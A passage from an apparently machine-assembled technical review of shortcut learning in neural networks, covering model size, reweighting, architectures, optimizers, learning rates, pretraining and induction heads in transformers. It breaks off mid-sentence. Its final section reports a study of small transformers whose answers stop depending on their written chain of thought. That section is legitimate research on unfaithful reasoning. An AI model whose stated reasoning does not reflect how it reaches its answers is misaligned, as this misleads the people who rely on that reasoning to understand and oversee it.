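The best small models could not fit all the training data. The narrowest CelebA network misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group. The large models classified every training example correctly and had higher average test accuracy, but they did much worse on new minority examples.

Under standard training, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size. The extra parameters in larger networks cancelled the benefit of reweighting the data, but the experiments do not show that large networks are worse than small ones without reweighting.

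### Two properties of the data

Sagawa and colleagues then built synthetic data to find out when increasing model size does harm. Each of the 3,000 examples had 100 core numbers and 100 shortcut numbers. Each core number was the label (+1 or −1) plus noise of variance 100. Each shortcut number was the shortcut's sign (also +1 or −1) plus noise of variance 1. The shortcut's sign agreed with the label in 90% of examples. Averaging an example's core numbers gives the right label 84% of the time, while averaging its shortcut numbers almost always gives the shortcut's sign.

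A small model had the best worst-group accuracy, 71.5%, while large models levelled off at about 45%. When pure noise replaced the shortcut, a large model did best.

The first property that mattered was the majority's share, p, which is how often the shortcut is right. At p = 0.5, large models did better on the worst group than every small one, but size did more harm as p rose. The second was the core feature's noise variance divided by the shortcut's, a ratio that rises as the input shows the shortcut more clearly relative to the core feature. Small models beat large ones only when this ratio was at least about 1. Making the shortcut clearer hardly affected the small models, but raising p hurt models of all sizes.

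### The cost of memorizing an example

To explain the pattern, Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear classifier whose inputs are one core number, one shortcut number and N noise coordinates. When N is large, the classifier can memorize individual examples through their noise, as in Puli and colleagues' linear task. If each example's noise has squared length σ², raising an example's margin by k this way adds k²/σ² to the squared weight norm. The max-margin classifier minimizes this norm, so it relies more on the feature that leaves less to memorize.

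A simplified calculation shows how this depends on p. Suppose that the shortcut has no noise, the core feature has noise variance 1, and there are so many examples, n, that memorization accounts for nearly all of the norm. A classifier with weight v on the shortcut leaves each majority example 1 − v short of the required margin and each minority example 1 + v short. The cheapest choice is v = 2p − 1, and the total cost is

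4p(1 − p)·n/σ².

A classifier that uses the core feature must also memorize examples, because noise leaves many in every group short of the margin. It needs a squared weight norm of at least about 0.46·n/σ², regardless of p. A classifier that uses the shortcut needs 0.64·n/σ² at p = 0.8 and 0.36·n/σ² at p = 0.9, so the shortcut has the smaller norm once p exceeds about 0.87.

The paper's theorem also covers classifiers that mix the two features. If the number of noise coordinates, N, is large enough, worst-group accuracy is at most one third with high probability. Without noise coordinates, the classifier cannot memorize, and reweighted training on unlimited data gives a worst-group accuracy above three quarters.

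The theorem's conditions are extreme. The majority must make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, and the minority must contain at least 100, so the training set needs more than 200,000 examples. The theorem also requires a large N but gives no threshold. For correlations like the 0.95 in Waterbirds, the evidence comes from the simulations and image experiments.

The theory also assumes that the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, so the explanation applies only if the network extracts the bird feature imperfectly. Sagawa and colleagues point out that an accurate core feature might have the same effect if it requires large weights. Nagarajan and colleagues' geometric skew is an example.

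Other studies have looked for memorization in trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that altering a small set of neurons sharply reduced accuracy on minority examples but had little effect on the majority. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) examined privacy attacks that try to determine whether an example was in the training set. In Waterbirds and CelebA, examples from the worst group were up to about ten times as vulnerable to these attacks as examples from other groups.

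### Why deleting examples works better than reweighting them

Once a linear model can fit all the data, reweighted and standard training converge to the same max-margin classifier, because reweighting doesn't change which classifier has the largest margin. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) makes a related argument for wide networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime.

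Subsampling deletes majority examples at random until all the groups are the same size, which lowers p to 0.5. The classifier no longer has to fit the deleted examples. In the calculation above, the squared weight norm needed per remaining example rises to 1/σ² with the shortcut and stays at 0.46/σ² with the core feature. Using the core feature now takes the smaller norm, even for a model that could memorize every example.

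On CelebA, subsampling kept 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on that subset reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group and 88.9% on average. The best small network, trained with reweighting on all the data, reached 74.4% and 88.7%. After subsampling, larger models did better on the worst group on CelebA, Waterbirds and the synthetic data. However, average accuracy was lower than with standard training, which reached 95.4% on CelebA.

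Reweighting can still help if training stops early or a penalty keeps the network's weights small. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that the benefit of reweighting sometimes faded during long training, while subsampling was more stable. Other kinds of weighting can change the solution even when the model is overparameterized. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error* (2024) examines one such method, in which suitable weights reduce error on the minority group but increase it on the majority group.

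LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balanced classes instead of groups, which requires only class labels. Giving the smaller class more weight, or sampling it more often, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments at first, but the gain collapsed as training continued. They suspect the networks overfitted the minority group within the smaller class. Deleting examples from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA but hurt performance on Waterbirds, where the larger class is landbirds and cutting it by a factor of 3.31 also removed most of the scarce landbirds on water.

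### Does the size effect hold for later models?

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), Pham, Chan and colleagues varied the width and depth of several image networks and of the language model BERT, using standard training. Larger models never did noticeably worse on the worst group. With random initial weights, size made little difference. With pretrained weights, larger models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and about the same on CelebA. On Waterbirds, replacing a pretrained ResNet-18 with a pretrained ResNet-152 cut worst-group error by about 18%.

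These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues in 2020, who also found no clear harm from size under standard training. The improvement in larger pretrained networks may come from the better features they learn in pretraining rather than from the extra parameters themselves, since networks trained from scratch did not improve with size.

LaBonte and colleagues extended the comparison to newer pretrained image networks, including ConvNeXt-V2 and the Swin Transformer, which they trained until the loss was close to zero. Larger models generally did better on the worst group, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes. The effect of size therefore depends on class balancing in pretrained networks too.

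Results for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, are less encouraging. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared models on UrbanCars, a set of car images with two shortcuts, the background and a second object. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on images where both shortcuts agreed with the label and 0.16 where both conflicted with it. Accuracy still correlated with the amount of training data in every group of images. Larger models seem to use context better, which helps little when the context is misleading. Because the models also differ in other ways, these correlations do not isolate the effect of size.

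Theory does not settle the effect of model size either. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives an exact limiting formula for the minority group's squared error in random-features regression. The majority and minority groups have identically distributed inputs, so the model cannot tell them apart, but their true coefficients differ. Plots of the formula show the minority's error falling or staying flat as an overparameterized model grows, but the paper does not prove this trend.

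The effect of model size on the minority group varies with the model and the task. In ordinary linear regression with little noise, extra parameters worsened predictions for the minority. In simulated classification with random features, a larger model helped the minority when the angle between the two groups' coefficient vectors was acute and harmed it when the angle was obtuse. If the groups share a core coefficient and have shortcut coefficients of equal magnitude and opposite sign, the angle is obtuse exactly when the shortcut coefficient is larger in magnitude than the core one. Larger models therefore harm the minority when the shortcut is the stronger signal, much as in the 2020 simulations.

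### Which cue different architectures choose

Networks of similar size can also differ in design, and *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) examined whether this changes which feature they learn. In the training images, several cues each predict the label perfectly. For example, every object in class 1 might be a small red square and every object in class 2 a medium green ellipse. The test images contain all combinations of the cues, so the network's answers show which cue it follows.

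In one study, researchers trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On simple drawn shapes, all three followed colour almost perfectly. The fully connected network and the transformer scored at chance, 33.3%, on every other cue, while the ResNet also responded somewhat to scale, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. On photographs of faces, all three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The rankings varied little over ten random initializations. When the researchers stopped colour from predicting the label, scale became the preferred cue.

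The agreement suggests that the order depends largely on the cues, at least for these datasets. The agreement does not extend to every feature, since a fully connected network could use the position shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons dataset but a convolutional network could not. The cues also never conflicted in training, so the experiment does not show how each architecture responds to training examples in which they conflict.

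### How much of parameter space each solution occupies

Scimeca and colleagues propose that networks learn colour because many more weight settings implement a colour rule than an orientation rule. To test this, they trained ResNets to follow each cue, using images in which only that cue predicted the label. They then shifted the weights in a random direction, retrained on the ambiguous images and recorded how large a shift it took to change which cue the network followed.

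Colour solutions withstood the largest shifts, followed by shape, scale and orientation. The order of preference is the same, except that scale comes before shape. The researchers also traced paths through weight space from a colour solution to an orientation solution, keeping the training loss near zero. Networks along these paths relied on colour until close to the orientation end.

Distance in weight space is an imperfect measure of how much of that space a solution occupies. Doubling one ReLU layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves the network's output the same but changes how much a given shift in the weights affects that output.

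The proposed reason for the difference in abundance is complexity. Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity as the number of parameters in the smallest ResNet that could fit it with less than 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. This order matches the ResNet's preferences. But the estimate partly measures how easily a ResNet learns each cue in training, so the match is not independent evidence that simplicity in a more abstract sense causes the preference.

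The theoretical link is a bound from Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019). If K(f) is the complexity of a function f, the probability that random weights produce f is at most about

2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b do not depend on f. Complex functions must therefore be rare among random networks. The bound does not imply that every simple function is common, and it says nothing directly about gradient descent, which does not choose weights at random.

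### What untrained networks compute

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, studied what an architecture favours before training. They gave networks random weights, computed their outputs over a grid of inputs and measured how complex the output patterns were. Their three measures of complexity (frequency, polynomial order and compressibility) mostly agreed.

ReLU networks produced simple, slowly varying functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with more layers or larger weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity. Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. In an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, changing the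 activation also changed how repetitive the generated sequences were.

Width had no effect on the complexity of random networks' functions. This is compatible with the harm from width on CelebA, because a wider network can still memorize more examples. Hermann and colleagues found that the shortcut bias of trained ReLU networks grew with depth, but random ReLU networks were equally simple at all depths, so this kind of complexity cannot explain the effect of depth.

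Part of the contrast between activations follows from algebra. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z), so multiplying a single hidden layer's weights and biases by α scales the layer's output without changing its shape. By contrast, tanh(αz) approaches a step function as α grows. The evidence for the wider claim, that each architecture has a preferred complexity that carries over to trained networks, comes from simulations. Teney and colleagues state this claim formally but do not prove it.

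### Changing the activation changes the feature

One experiment tested the claim on images of digits beside a band of uniform brightness. The target was a number proportional to the digit, and the brightness matched it in 97% of the training images. A factor α multiplied the input to each activation in a two-layer network. With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, the network used the brightness when α was small. The network predicted best from the digit at an intermediate α, and those predictions got worse again at larger values.

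Changing the activation therefore changed which feature the network used. Complexity may not be the only reason, because α also multiplies the effect of each weight update on the activation's input, which alters the speed of learning. Shah and colleagues had tried four activation functions on their slab data, and the networks relied on the simple feature with all of them, so swapping one standard activation for another does not always change which feature a network uses.

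Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, learned the activation function. They represented it as straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the points fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the points to reduce the network's validation error.

They applied this to a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR. A fully connected ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and scored at chance, 10%, when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then learned two activation functions, one using validation images in which only the digit was informative and the other using images in which only the photograph was. When networks with these activation functions were trained on the same ambiguous data, each shifted towards the half of the image that had been informative in validation.

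The experiment is good evidence that networks trained by gradient descent need not rely on the simpler feature. Using the method as a remedy requires validation data in which the shortcut no longer works, so someone must already know which feature to avoid. On ordinary image classification, the method found activation functions much like ReLU and its smooth variant GELU, with little gain in accuracy.

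The shift towards the photograph was also incomplete. The network remained less accurate on the photographs than one trained on photographs with uninformative digits. Without early stopping, the network eventually went back to relying mainly on the digit.

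## Optimizer, learning rate, regularization and pretraining

Training settings can change which feature a network uses, even when the data and architecture are fixed. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, has one of the largest measured effects.

### Large learning rates

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at a range of learning rates, increasing the rate until training diverged or accuracy collapsed. In most cases, they trained each network until it classified every training example correctly. Larger rates generally made the networks more accurate on test data where the shortcut was uninformative. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy over each range, in percent. The CelebA figures are for the worst group.

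| Dataset | Network | p | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of bits | Fully connected | 0.9 | 55.3 | 85.7 |
| Colored-MNIST | Fully connected | 0.975 | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Colored-MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.975 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Colored-MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.975 | 55.7 | 86.4 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ten classes | ResNet-18 | 0.9 | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| CelebA | Pretrained Swin Transformer | Natural | 40.9 | 48.2 |

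On Colored-MNIST, the learning rate made a difference of 3 percentage points for the fully connected network and 31 for the ResNet-50. How much a large network relies on a shortcut may therefore depend heavily on the learning rate.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Early in training, the network follows the shortcut and misclassifies the minority examples. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident on both groups. They prove that the ratio of the minority's loss to the majority's then grows roughly exponentially. Suppose the majority makes up 97.5% of examples (p = 0.975), and the network gives majority examples a margin of m and minority examples −m. The minority accounts for about 10% of the total loss at m = 1 and about 95% at m = 5.

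The minority's share of the gradient grows more slowly, because no example's influence can exceed 1. At m = 5, the minority's total push on the shortcut's weights is about four times the majority's. The two pushes balance at m = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 3.7 here. Small steps would approach that balance gradually, while a large step can overshoot it. The minority examples then push the shortcut's weights back down.

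According to Barsbey and colleagues, these large updates repeatedly reset the neurons that encode the shortcut. In a ResNet-18 trained on Colored-MNIST at a high learning rate, some neurons responded more to the digit after about ten steps and others responded more to the colour. Nearly all the digit neurons still responded more to the digit at the end of training, but the colour neurons often changed. In Qiu and colleagues' bit-string experiments, by contrast, shortcut neurons almost always kept the shortcut.

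The evidence for the mechanism is mostly correlational. Across learning rates, test accuracy rose with the maximum share of a batch's loss that came from minority examples. A second proposition shows that the shortcut neurons receive much larger gradients than the core neurons, but it assumes the core neurons have already stopped changing, so it partly assumes its conclusion.

Puli and colleagues suggested that large learning rates help by making margins more equal. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite on two datasets, where the majority and minority losses were closer at low learning rates.

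Other settings had effects of similar size. A ResNet-18 reached 47.5% accuracy on the ten-class MNIST-CIFAR data with the best learning rate, 47.1% with the best penalty on squared weights, 46.4% with the best momentum and 46.2% with the best batch size. The learning rate stood out more because it also made the networks easy to compress.

### Noise from small batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise that full-batch descent does not have. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) predict that full-batch training favours the shortcut and small batches favour the core feature.

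They define shortcut bias as (1 − A + B)/2, where A is how often the network gives the same answer to two inputs that share the core feature but differ in the shortcut, and B is how often it gives the same answer to two inputs that share the shortcut but differ in the core feature. The bias is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and 0 for one that follows only the core feature.

The analysis assumes that the network already contains two separate subnetworks, one for each feature. It treats each training example as a player in a game. The example's strategy is the subnetwork that its gradient mainly trains, and its payoff is the reduction in its loss. The strategy with the higher payoff gains players, and a few players also switch at random.

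The payoffs depend on how much training each subnetwork has had. Take 0.4 for the shortcut and 0.02 for the core feature, and suppose that each strategy trains the other subnetwork half as strongly as its own. The formulas then give these payoffs:

| Example's strategy | When the update trains the core subnetwork | When the update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.18 | −0.59 |
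| Shortcut | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The result would be best for every example if they all used the core strategy. But full-batch training applies the same average update to every example, and the core strategy gives a better result than the shortcut only if at least 57% of the examples already use it. As random switching between strategies becomes rare, the long-run probability that every example uses the shortcut approaches 1.

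Random batches remove this threshold. If only four examples use the core strategy and they happen to land in the same batch of four, each gets 1.18 while the others get 0.59, so the core strategy spreads. By the theorem, the long-run probability of the core strategy approaches 1 for a large enough dataset.

These theorems describe the game, but Li and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent follows its rules. They also acknowledge that the game's batches divide up a weighted number of examples, so they do not correspond exactly to real batches. Neither theorem includes p, although the share of exceptions strongly affects the outcome in other theories and in experiments.

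In the paper's experiments on Colored-MNIST at p = 0.9, smaller batches reduced shortcut bias, while adding noise to the images increased it. A separate comparison used test data with the same colour correlation as the training data. Full-batch training reached 97.10% accuracy, and batches of 128 reached 98.06%. If all the errors were on minority images, the error rates on that group would be 29% and 19%, but the paper does not report how the errors divided between the groups.

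The prediction seems to conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR theorem, in which SGD ends up relying on the shortcut. But their theorem covers only a limited number of steps, and it assumes large batches and a minority share that shrinks towards zero. The game has unlimited time and starts with a core subnetwork already in place, so it leaves out the slowest stage of the XOR problem, in which the network forms the core feature.

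### Adam and SGD

The optimizer Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Without the running averages, Adam becomes sign descent, in which every weight moves by the same amount and its gradient determines only the direction.

Sign descent weakens the early advantage of a large or common feature. In Puli and colleagues' linear data, the shortcut contributes 80 times as much to the score as the core feature after the first step of ordinary gradient descent. Sign descent moves both weights by the same amount, so the ratio is 10, which is the ratio of the features' scales.

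*The Rich and the Simple* proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks. The data have linear and slab coordinates like those in Shah and colleagues' theorem, but with Gaussian noise. Gradient descent turns every hidden neuron towards the linear coordinate. Sign descent turns the neurons with positive output weights diagonally, so the network uses both coordinates. The gradient on the slab coordinate is small, as in that theorem, but sign descent uses only the gradient's sign.

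The theorem assumes unlimited data and a loss under which every example always has the same influence, so it does not cover gradient starvation. Both coordinates are useful at test time, so the theorem shows that sign descent uses more features but not that it avoids shortcuts. In the paper's simulations of these data, Adam improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The differences on benchmarks with shortcuts varied widely. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

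| Dataset | Network | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, p = 0.95 | ResNet-18 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 14.2 ± 3.2 |
| Waterbirds | Pretrained ResNet-50 | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | Pretrained ResNet-50 | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | Pretrained BERT | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | Pretrained BERT | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

Adam's gains over SGD on Waterbirds and CelebA are within the reported variation. On MNIST-CIFAR, Adam improved the features the network represented more than its use of them in predictions. After the researchers refitted the last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy was 71.0% with SGD and 84.7% with Adam.

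Some of Adam's advantage may come from the choice of learning rates. The MNIST-CIFAR networks were trained using SGD with an initial rate of 0.001, which is at the bottom of the range Barsbey and colleagues tried for a ResNet-18 on their ten-class version. On CivilComments, average accuracy was 11 points lower with SGD, so the SGD networks there may have trained poorly.

Long training with Adam does not necessarily remove the shortcut either. *The Rich and the Simple* cites a proof that, on linearly separable data, a linear classifier trained with Adam approaches the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. In the earlier geometric skew example, that solution gives both features a weight of 0.91. A new example with a core value of 0.1·y and a reversed shortcut then has a margin of −0.82, almost as bad as the −0.85 under the ordinary max-margin classifier.

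### When equal learning speeds do harm

Muon, a newer optimizer, goes further in equalizing learning speeds. It makes all nonzero singular values of each layer's update matrix approximately equal, so strong and weak directions grow at the same rate. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares a simplified version with gradient descent in two-layer linear networks. Gradient descent learns a component of strength s in a time proportional to 1/s, starting with the strongest. The simplified Muon learns all components at once, each in a time proportional to √s, so it finishes the weakest first.

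Whether SGD or Muon better learns the intended feature depends on which feature is stronger. In one experiment, a convolutional network was trained on MNIST digits with one extra pixel whose position identified the digit, so both features predicted every training label. On images without the pixel, SGD did better than Muon if the training pixel had been faint, and Muon did better if it had been bright. A proposed explanation is that SGD concentrates on the dominant feature, which is the digit when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright. SGD could also outperform Adam on this task, contrary to the usual pattern.

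The comparison uses each network's peak accuracy on images without the extra pixel, so choosing when to stop training requires data free of the shortcut. The pixel also always indicated the correct label, so the result does not show how the optimizers respond to images where it indicates the wrong one.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) temporarily moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Its designers wanted solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that SAM also helps networks learn features they would otherwise neglect.

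One analysis of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) uses a network that computes an easy feature and a hard one separately, then adds them with final weights v₁ and v₂. Its simplified version of SAM moves only these final weights in the direction that increases the loss. This lowers each weight in proportion to how well its feature already predicts the labels.

Suppose the easy feature has weight v₁ = 3, the hard feature has weight v₂ = 1, and their values in the direction of the correct label are 1 and 0.2 for every example. An uphill move of length 1 changes the weights to 2.02 and 0.80, and the margin falls from 3.2 to 2.2. Each example then has 2.6 times as much influence on the update. The easy feature loses a larger share of its weight, so the push on the layers that compute it rises by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2.1 for the hard feature.

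Springer and colleagues added the change in example influence and the change in relative learning speed separately in a toy problem with a linear feature and a spiral one. Each change alone improved the spiral feature, and together they matched the benefit of simplified SAM.

On image datasets, they retrained the last layer on balanced data to decode each feature. The table gives error rates in percent.

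| Dataset | Feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird (core) | 11.7 ± 2.3 | 7.8 ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | Background (shortcut) | 21.8 ± 1.0 | 19.7 ± 2.0 |
| CelebA | Hair colour (core) | 10.9 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| CelebA | Gender (shortcut) | 20.9 ± 0.9 | 15.1 ± 1.1 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Photograph (core) | 12.7 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.5 |

SAM made both kinds of feature easier to decode. On CelebA, decoding improved more for gender, the shortcut, so SAM does not specifically favour core features. These tests measure which features a network represents, not which one determines its output. Barsbey and colleagues measured the outputs of networks trained with a variant, adaptive SAM. The best setting reached 91.0% on Colored-MNIST but 34.1% on ten-class MNIST-CIFAR, below the 47.5% from tuning the learning rate.

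### Weight decay, early stopping and reweighting

The effect of weight decay and early stopping depends on whether the solution at the end of long training uses the shortcut. In Nagarajan and colleagues' four-point model, it does not. Adding weight decay of ½λ(w_c² + w_s²) to their exponential loss gives these solutions at p = 0.9:

| Weight decay λ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut weight divided by core weight |
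|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 0.001 | 4.84 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.00001 | 8.83 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Strong weight decay, much like early stopping, leaves the model more dependent on the shortcut here. In the earlier ridge regression example, the ratio of the shortcut weight to the core weight rises with the penalty and approaches zero as the penalty approaches zero.

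In the four-point model, reweighting the two groups equally keeps the shortcut's weight at zero at every penalty and at every stage of training.

When the max-margin classifier uses the shortcut, the benefit of reweighting is temporary. In the geometric-skew example, equal group weights make the initial gradient on the shortcut's weight zero. But the minority examples have large values of the core feature, so the classifier soon fits them and their influence fades. The majority examples then increase the shortcut's weight. The benefit lasts only if training stops before this happens or a regularization penalty is large enough to keep the minority examples influential.

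A very small weight penalty does not help, because the solution approaches the max-margin classifier as the penalty goes to zero. Spectral decoupling and margin control avoid this by penalizing the network's outputs instead of its weights.

Weight decay has had opposite effects in different experiments. A strong penalty greatly reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds under standard training. When Barsbey and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on Colored-MNIST, accuracy ranged from 71.7% to 89.7% across penalty strengths. Combining a penalty with a high learning rate raised the best accuracy to 94.3%.

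One possible explanation is that a moderate penalty discourages the network from memorizing exceptions and so favours a core feature that can fit them with smaller weights. A stronger penalty may prevent the network from fitting the exceptions at all, and the shortcut then gives the lowest loss.

### Pretraining

Pretraining changes the starting point of training. If a network already represents the core feature strongly, early gradients may favour that feature. In the two-number linear model, this amounts to increasing the core feature's scale.

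A head start also lets the network learn a feature sooner if it would otherwise learn that feature late. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's one-neuron calculation at p = 0.95, the core weight catches up with the shortcut at time 27 if it starts at 0.001, and at time 10 if it starts at 0.1.

The clearest controlled evidence on pretraining comes from Lim and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs, in which pretraining alone made a ResNet-18 rely less on colour and more on species. However, the network was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes both animals, so it had already learned the core feature, species. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' network kept using the slab features it was pretrained on.

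Pretraining could also strengthen a shortcut, because general image collections teach networks about backgrounds too. On Waterbirds, pretraining seems to help networks learn the bird more than the background. In Springer and colleagues' pretrained networks, the error in decoding the bird after SGD training was about half the error in decoding the background. Hermann and colleagues had concluded from networks trained from scratch that the background was more available than the bird. But Springer and colleagues had no networks trained from scratch for comparison, and training on bird labels would itself make the bird easier to decode.

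Pretraining may also reduce the effect of the other settings. Changing the learning rate made a difference of 7 points for a pretrained transformer on CelebA but 23 points for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on Colored-MNIST. Adam helped much more with models trained from scratch on MNIST-CIFAR than with pretrained models on Waterbirds or CelebA. The datasets also differ in these comparisons, so they cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, and Adam's large gains with pretrained BERT do not fit the pattern.

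## Transformers and language models

In the image datasets, the core feature and the shortcut are different properties of the input, such as a bird and its background. A shortcut in a language model can also be a procedure. Two procedures can use the same words and give the same answer on every training text, but only one works when the text has a different layout.

### Copying by content or by position

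Current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention heads control how much information each token takes from the tokens before it. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the head gives most weight to the token that followed the first "Ada", and the model predicts "Lovelace". Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021.

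*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies when a transformer learns this general procedure. Each sequence has ℓ random tokens, a trigger token, an output token, ℓ more random tokens and the trigger again. The model must then predict the output token, which an induction head does by finding the token after the first trigger.

The two random stretches are equally long in training, so position alone also gives the answer. If the second trigger is at position T, the output token is at position (T + 1)/2. With ℓ = 3, for example, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. This positional shortcut is right on every training sequence (p = 1) but generally fails when the two stretches differ in length.

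### How varied lengths weaken the shortcut

The variety of lengths in the training data determines which procedure the model learns. If q_ℓ is the share of sequences with length ℓ, Kawata and colleagues define the max-sum ratio as

R = (largest value of q_ℓ/ℓ)/(sum of q_ℓ/ℓ over all lengths).

R is 1 when every sequence has the same length. When lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common, it is 0.27.

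Their theorem gives a threshold for R of order 1/K, where K is the number of different trigger tokens. The trained model copies correctly for every combination of lengths if R is below a certain multiple of 1/K, and fails on some sequences if R is above a larger multiple.

The first training step puts both procedures into the attention weights. The positional shortcut needs a separate association for every length, such as "from position 9, attend to position 5", and only sequences of that length strengthen each one. The induction head's rule is the same at every length, so the signals from all lengths add up, but it needs a separate association for each trigger, which divides its strength by K. The strongest positional association is therefore about R·K times as strong as each induction association. The factor 1/ℓ arises because the untrained model spreads its attention evenly, so each token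 in a longer sequence gets a smaller share.

Longer sequences can lower R more efficiently than a wider range of lengths. With 10 triggers, a threshold of exactly 1/10 and equally common lengths, the range must extend to 12,367 if it starts at 1, but only to 26 if it starts at 10. The distribution that meets the condition with the least compute uses lengths 1 to 10, with each length's frequency proportional to the length. If compute grows with the square of the length, this distribution needs about a sixth as much per sequence as using lengths 10 to 26 equally often.

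In this setting, varied data can favour the core procedure even when the shortcut is never wrong in training (p = 1), because variety makes the shortcut less available without making it less predictive. Several theories in earlier sections predict instead that nothing in training would move a network away from such a shortcut.

### Assumptions and experiments

The theorem covers a one-layer transformer whose weights start at zero. Training consists of one large gradient step on the output weights and one on the attention weights. Each token's input also includes the identity of the previous token, which a standard transformer would need another layer to compute. A finite-data version requires a number of examples that grows roughly as the fifth power of the vocabulary size.

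The result also depends on how the model represents positions. The model gives each position its own unrelated code, so it must learn the shortcut separately for each length. A model that could calculate the midpoint directly might learn one positional rule for all lengths, and variety in length would then weaken the shortcut less. Kawata and colleagues leave other position codes to future work.

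Researchers trained one-layer models on 8,192 sequences, choosing the shortest and longest lengths between 3 and 15. They then moved the first trigger in 1,024 test sequences so that the token at the midpoint was no longer the answer. Accuracy tended to rise as the longest training length increased, and models with more triggers needed more variety. When the range of lengths was narrow, models more often gave the token at the midpoint, as expected if they relied on the positional shortcut.

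A three-layer transformer trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer, showed the same trend with lengths up to 40, though the transition was less sharp. These experiments support the predicted effect of variety, but they do not test the exact threshold in a large language model.

Studies of in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, have found a similar effect. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers consistently shifted from memorizing their training tasks to using a general solution as those tasks became more varied. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), models trained on more than about 256 random processes could memorize only some of them.

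### When a model skips its written reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The reasoning is unfaithful if the answer does not actually depend on those steps. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this with small transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. Each example has the form

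a × b − c → d − c → o,

where d is the product a × b and o is the answer. (Some examples use addition instead of subtraction.) The model can calculate o from the written step, which takes one operation, or directly from the prompt, which takes two.

Wang and colleagues added errors to the training data without changing the answers. The prompt noise ε₁, tested from 0.01 to 0.5, was the probability of replacing a or b in the prompt with a random number. The reasoning noise ε₂, tested from 0 to 0.9, was the probability of replacing d in the written step.

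They measured reliance on the written step in two main ways. First, they replaced d with a random number and recorded how often the model's preferred answer stayed the same. A rate near 0 means the answer depends on the step, and a rate near 1 means the model ignores it. Second, they measured the share of incorrect written steps that the model still followed with the correct answer.

Both measures stayed near zero until the reasoning noise passed a threshold, then rose sharply. The threshold depended on the prompt noise. Three-layer models ended up with different procedures after 62,500 training steps:

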